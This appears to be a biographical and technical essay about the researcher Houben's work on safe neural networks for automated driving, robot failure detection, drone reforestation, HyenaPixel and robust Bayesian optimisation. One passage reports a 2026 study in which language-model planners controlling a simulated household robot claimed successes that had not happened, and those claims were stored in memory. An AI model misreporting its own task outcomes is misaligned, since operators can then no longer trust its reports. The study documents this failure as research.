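The last two chapters, on architecture and compression, are mainly about speed, because a network must respond in time for the car to brake. A network can save computing time by sharing its early layers between several tasks, such as detecting objects and estimating distance. Compression removes unimportant weights or stores weights with fewer digits. Firas Mualla of the supplier ZF cited a method that had shrunk two older image classifiers by factors of 35 and 49 without loss of accuracy, but an already compact network by a factor of only about 10. Falk Kappel and Serin Varghese cited evidence that careless compression makes networks easier to attack.

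### Houben's stated views and the survey's limits

The main conclusion of the introduction that Houben signed is that a safety argument for a complex system will often need several safety mechanisms, since most address only one insufficiency. The method chapters support this well, but they also show why simply adding mechanisms is not enough. For example, an engineer who compresses a network has to test its robustness again.

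In their article, Houben and Mock wrote that "a comprehensive solution does not seem imminent at present", though they considered the existing methods highly relevant in practice. In the survey's unsigned discussion, Houben and colleagues went further, writing that neither the methods they reviewed nor future extensions of them would be enough to make machine learning systems safe, because there are limits to how well anyone can quantify complex real-world situations. They called for practical experience with the methods, a tight argument built on the resulting evidence, and tests of that argument in various situations.

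This advice is sensible but offers a safety engineer little guidance. The introduction promises an outlook on how to turn a set of mechanisms into a safety argumentation, but the discussion spends only a few sentences on it, with no worked example and no indication of how much evidence would be enough. The discussion ends with the belief that new science, the size of the market and public interest will bring about trustworthy AI. It offers no argument for this, and a large market can also tempt companies to launch a product too early.

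According to his Lamarr profile, Houben aims to make sure that AI "can be used and accepted in many more areas". This aim and the survey suggest that he sees safety work as necessary for using neural networks more widely. A limited search found no statement by him on AI regulation, language models or catastrophic risk from AI.

Houben's work came closest to regulation with the 2021 German guide to assessing AI systems. Its English translation, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), lists the European Commission's draft AI regulation among the publications with essential guidelines for trustworthy AI, but calls for more concrete requirements. The guide covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each of these, an assessor works out how much protection the application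 needs, then analyses the risks, sets criteria and checks the developer's measures against them. Houben is not one of the translation's ten authors, so the guide is weak evidence of his own views on the law.

### The 2022 book

*Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* grew out of the survey. In the preface, Fingscheidt recalled that when he saw a first draft, he thought it should become the core of a book instead of remaining a project document. He edited the volume with Houben and Gottschalk, a mathematician in Wuppertal, and Springer published it in June 2022. The 76-page survey makes up the first part. The second part consists of 14 research chapters, some by people outside the project, and Houben is not an author of any of them. The economics ministry paid to make the book free to read.

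In one of these chapters, Simon Burton, Mock and three others addressed the question that the survey had left open. They constructed an assurance case, or safety argumentation, and proposed criteria for accepting a network. In another chapter, Akila and three others examined neuron coverage, a way of judging tests by how much of a network they activate.

### Standards and the successor project

KI Absicherung presented its results in Berlin on 23 June 2022. In its announcement, Fraunhofer IAIS credited the project with creating an industry consensus on how to build a safety argumentation from evidence. But two weeks later, Blank, Hüger and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* that this consensus was still to be achieved. They came from Bosch, BMW, IAIS and Volkswagen's software company Cariad.

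IAIS also said the results would go to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is unclear how much of the project's work ended up in the specification.

A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, started in March 2025 and will run until February 2028. It builds on the results of KI Absicherung and uses ISO/PAS 8800 alongside older car safety standards. It covers the whole life of an AI function, including monitoring after the car is on the road. The test case is again pedestrian detection, beginning with static scenes and moving on to complex traffic. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinates the project with the software company DXC Luxoft. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros, and DLR's *Safe AI Engineering* gives the ministry's contribution as 17.2 million euros.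 Houben's university is not among the partners.

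## The professorship at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg

Besides holding his professorship, Houben is international affairs representative and heads the examination board for the master's programme in Autonomous Systems, according to his staff page at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg (H-BRS). He has also kept his connection to Fraunhofer IAIS, which several of his papers from 2024 to 2026 list as a second affiliation.

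The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems introduced him in 2021 as a researcher in perception for autonomous robots, particularly self-driving cars. The four projects on his staff page fit that field, and his announced focus on robustness, reliability and interpretability, only loosely:

- INNERVATE assesses how well a driver carries out a manoeuvre, finds the mistakes in the measurements and explains how to avoid them.
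- GARRULUS develops drones that survey damaged forests and sow trees.
- DKZ.2R, a data literacy centre for the Rhine-Ruhr region, helps researchers from all fields with data analysis, data management and high-performance computing.
- The Digital Twin-4-Multiphysics Lab works on computer models of cities and industrial plants that take in live data.

Houben leads the last three jointly with colleagues. INNERVATE comes closest to interpretability, but Paul Plöger, a retired professor, leads it, and it explains human drivers' errors rather than a neural network's. None of the four is about self-driving cars. Most of Houben's recent work on reliability is in papers with younger researchers, and the machines in them are robot arms.

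### Detecting robot failures

A robot following a fixed sequence of actions may carry on after dropping the object it was supposed to deliver. H-BRS's *Visual Failure Detection in Robotics* describes Santosh Thoduka's doctoral project, which aims to detect such failures using cameras and other sensors so that the robot can continue, call for help or try to fix the problem.

In *Enhancing Video-Based Robot Failure Detection Using Task Knowledge* (2025), Thoduka, Houben and colleagues used ARMBench, a collection of about 20,000 videos of a warehouse robot moving packages. Some packages open, fall apart or spill their contents on the way. The group first corrected about 1,100 wrong labels.

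Their network uses only 32 frames per video. In a one-minute video, evenly spaced frames are almost two seconds apart, so a short failure can fall between them. But a robot's control program provides the start and end times of each action. The group therefore took frames only from the time between picking up the package and letting go of it, when most failures happen, and cropped them to the gripper and the nearest container. During training they also sampled one randomly chosen action more densely than the others.

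They measured the result with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The score rose from 77.9 to 80.0 percent, and to 81.4 when the program combined its answers for several selections of frames from the same video. It was 82.1 with frames chosen around the true moment of failure, which a real robot would not know, so a better choice of frames could add little more. The best version found more of the packages that fell apart and raised fewer false alarms, but it still detected only 67.9 percent of the opened packages, the same as before.

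Thoduka's network learns from labelled examples of these two failures and cannot name a third. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, with Houben among the authors, took a different approach. Their program stores images from normal runs, each converted by a neural network into a list of numbers zₖ. It converts every new camera image into a list z in the same way and raises an alarm if

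min d(z, zₖ) > τ

where d is the distance between two lists and τ is a threshold. In other words, it reacts when the new image resembles none of the stored ones, whatever the reason. The robot then pauses for a few seconds, in case the obstacle is a hand that will soon move away. If that does not help, it makes a small random movement, and as a last resort it returns to a promising starting position and tries again.

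The group tested this on an arm that reached for a door handle and on another that placed an object in a bowl. In both cases the method helped the robot succeed more often when something unexpected happened, but it sometimes stopped a run that the robot could have finished. A needless pause delays a robot arm by a few seconds, but a car that stopped in traffic for every unfamiliar sight would be dangerous, so the method would not transfer easily to Houben's earlier work on driving.

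Failure detection is also a weak point when a large language model does the planning. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) used several such models to control a simulated robot in a two-room home. One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, and another was to swap two objects. The model chose from commands such as "look around", "move to" and "grab", and reported at the end of each task whether it had succeeded. A separate program checked the state of the simulated home.

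The models completed structured tasks and changed their plans after setbacks, but they also reported successes that had not happened and failed to work through tasks given in sequence. Errors in perception or grasping cannot explain this, because the simulator supplied the positions of objects as text and attached an object to the arm as soon as the arm was close enough. False reports can also disrupt later tasks, because the system stores each report in a memory that the model searches before new tasks. The paper's example log comes from Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better. Houben is the last author of the paper, which judges language models only as planners for household robots.

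### Sowing trees by drone

Houben leads the GARRULUS project with the computer scientist Alexander Asteroth. The project began before Houben's professorship, and its first phase ran from July 2021 to December 2022, according to H-BRS's *GARRULUS*. H-BRS says it started when Asteroth offered a doctoral position to Ahmad Drak, who now manages the project.

Storms, drought and bark beetles have destroyed about half of the spruce in North Rhine-Westphalia, and H-BRS estimates that around 135,000 hectares need replanting. Reforestation subsidies in Germany averaged 8,979 euros per hectare in 2020 and early 2021. At that rate, replanting the whole area would take about 1.2 billion euros in subsidies. The state is funding GARRULUS with 1.78 million euros, and its forestry agency, Wald und Holz NRW, contributes expertise and test plots.

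H-BRS's *Reforestation using AI and drones* (2026) describes how the system gets from an aerial image to a seed in the ground:

1. A survey drone photographs the area, and the team turns the images into a detailed map.
2. A neural network marks tree stumps, vegetation and bare soil on the map.
3. A program uses this information to propose the places where a seed is most likely to germinate. The project also aims to estimate site conditions such as soil moisture.
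4. A seeding drone hovers 10 to 15 metres above each place and, under human control, shoots or drops a capsule of seeds and nutrients into the soil.
5. A drone returns later to look for seedlings.

An error in step 2 affects the later steps. If the network misses a stump, the capsule may land on wood, while a false detection loses the team one possible planting site. Because seed is scarce, missing a stump is usually worse, so recall for obstacles matters more than precision.

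Wasil, Drak and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Forest Floor Segmentation*, tested this step on 0.3 hectares of cleared land in the Arnsberg Forest. They started from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects in any image but does not name them. Retraining all of SAM would take a lot of computing power, so they left most of its weights alone and added small trainable parts. One such method, LoRA, replaces the output W₀x of a layer with

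W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

where x is the input, W₀ holds the original weights, B and A are two narrow matrices of new weights, r is their width, and α sets the strength of the change. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With r = 4, as in the experiment, B and A together contain only 8,000.

The score was the Jaccard coefficient, the overlap measure from Houben's traffic sign benchmark, averaged over the classes. Unmodified SAM scored 0.151, LoRA scored 0.410, and the best method, which had about twice as many trainable weights as LoRA, scored 0.416. This is a large improvement over unmodified SAM but still a low score for choosing planting sites. Precision was 0.83 and recall was 0.72, though for sowing it would be better if recall were the higher of the two.

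Wasil and colleagues partly blamed the labels. The people marking the images had overlooked a lot of dead wood and had labelled upside-down logs as debris, although these look like stumps. Missing labels in the test images would lower precision, not recall, but in the training images they can teach a network to ignore dead wood. Resolution may also be a problem, since one pixel covers about 10 centimetres and a stump 30 centimetres across is only three pixels wide. Because the training and test images came from the same small field, the scores do not indicate how well the network would do in another forest.

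The seeding hardware took longer. H-BRS announced a patent for the sowing mechanism in *Reforestation with drones* (2024), but that year the device could plant only dummy capsules, according to the university's *Seed capsule*, an advertisement for a student project to develop a real one. On 6 August 2026 the team demonstrated a prototype to the state's agriculture minister, Silke Gorißen. Houben said the approach had "addressed all critical issues relating to technological feasibility". His claim goes beyond the published evidence, because the announcement doesn't say how many capsules had produced seedlings. Asteroth named the better test, which is whether a seedling appears in spring exactly where the model had predicted a good location. The project runs until December 2026.

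### HyenaPixel

SAM's image encoder relies on attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part but requires a lot of computation for large images. In *HyenaPixel*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2024) looked for a replacement that requires less. Julian Spravil works at IAIS, and Sven Behnke had been Houben's group leader in Bonn.

Their network first divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 4 by 4, which gives a feature map of 56 by 56, or N = 3,136 positions. Attention calculates a weight for every pair of positions, or N² = 9,834,496 weights. A convolution applies a fixed pattern of learned weights, the filter, at every position. If the filter is as large as the map, doing this directly also takes about N² steps. But a fast Fourier transform can convert the map and the filter into frequencies, where the convolution becomes a simple multiplication. The number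 of steps then grows like N log₂ N, which is about 36,400 here, or 270 times less than N². Doubling the image's width and height multiplies N² by 16, but N log₂ N by less than 5.

These figures describe growth, not running time, since each step takes a different amount of time. The filter must also be larger than the map. It needs 2 × 56 − 1 = 111 positions on each side to reach the opposite corner from any position.

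A fixed filter cannot adapt to the image as attention does. HyenaPixel makes up for some of this with multiplication. It computes three versions of the map, q, k and v, and outputs

y = g(q · k) · v

where g is the long convolution and the dots stand for multiplication position by position. The group also built a version called bidirectional Hyena, which strings all 3,136 positions together in one long row and so has no built-in notion of which pixels lie above or below each other.

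The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard test with 1,000 types of object. ConvFormer uses small convolutions, and CAFormer combines them with attention.

| Correct answers, in percent | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaPixel | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Bidirectional Hyena | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| ConvFormer | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| CAFormer | 83.6 | 85.5 |

The version without built-in neighbourhoods did better than HyenaPixel, which is surprising for images. Both came close to CAFormer but did not beat it. They also did not save computation at this image size. The small HyenaPixel network needs 4.9 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for the small CAFormer. CAFormer uses attention only in its later layers, where the map has shrunk to 14 by 14 positions or fewer and the N² computation is no longer a problem.

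HyenaPixel did better at finding objects, scoring 52.6 on the COCO detection benchmark against 52.3 for CAFormer. Its advantage was greatest when the test required precise boxes. But it scored 48.1 at labelling every pixel of a scene, below the 49.8 of the best attention-based competitor. Such large filters may not be necessary for classification. When Spravil and colleagues replaced them with 9 by 9 filters in a smaller network, accuracy stayed at 80.3 percent. Small filters in successive layers can also combine information from the whole image.

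### Robust Entropy Search

*Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Weichert, Kister and colleagues, 2024) dealt with robustness in a different sense. Engineers often look for the best settings of a process when each trial is slow or expensive. Bayesian optimisation uses the trials so far to build a statistical model, which predicts the result of any new trial and how uncertain that prediction is. It then uses the model to choose the next trial.

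Some conditions are under control in the laboratory but not in use, such as temperature or humidity. Let x be the settings the engineer can always choose, θ the conditions that will later vary, and f(x, θ) the error to minimise. The robust optimum is

x*, θ* = arg min over x, arg max over θ, of f(x, θ)

Robust optimization finds the worst θ for each x, then picks the x whose worst case is least bad. Suppose setting A has an error of 2 on cool days and 9 on hot days, and setting B has errors of 5 and 6. An ordinary search for the smallest error picks A, but the robust optimum is B because its error is at most 6.

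Robust Entropy Search chooses the next trial as follows:

1. It fits the statistical model to all results so far.
2. It draws a random function that is consistent with the model and calculates that function's worst case for every x, along with its robust optimum.
3. It treats these values as if they were true. No result may then exceed the worst case for its x, and no worst case may lie below the optimum. This narrows the model's predictions, more in some places than in others.
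4. It runs the trial for which the prediction narrows most, because that trial should reveal most about the robust optimum.

For step 4, the program calculates

½ ln(v + σ²) − ½ ln(v′ + σ²)

for every possible trial, where v is the variance of the prediction before step 3, v′ is the variance after it, and σ² is the measurement noise. If the sum of variance and noise falls from 4 to 1, the value is 0.69. If it doesn't change, the value is zero and the trial is not worth running.

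The group compared the method with StableOpt, an existing robust method, and with several methods that ignore the worst case. Over 50 runs on each of several artificial problems, its median result was better than StableOpt's on nearly all of them, although StableOpt's best runs were often better. For a practical test, the group used a simulation of pressing sheet metal into shape, which took 12 minutes per trial. The goal was to find the friction value for which simulated and measured forces agreed best under the least favourable of three clamping forces. After ten trials, the method had found a considerably better value than a standard non-robust method. The group did not include StableOpt in this test, so the result is stronger evidence for searching for a robust optimum than for this particular method.

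The engineers now use that friction value as a "safe estimate" when they do not know the clamping force. "Safe" means that the estimate holds up in the worst of the conditions considered. In some other work on Bayesian optimisation, it means that the trials themselves are harmless, but this method may well try bad settings if they are informative. The paper gives no mathematical guarantee, and the method depends on a statistical model that fits the problem. Dorina Weichert and Alexander Kister had the idea, and Weichert wrote the code and the first draft. Houben's contribution, according to the paper, was to revise the manuscript.
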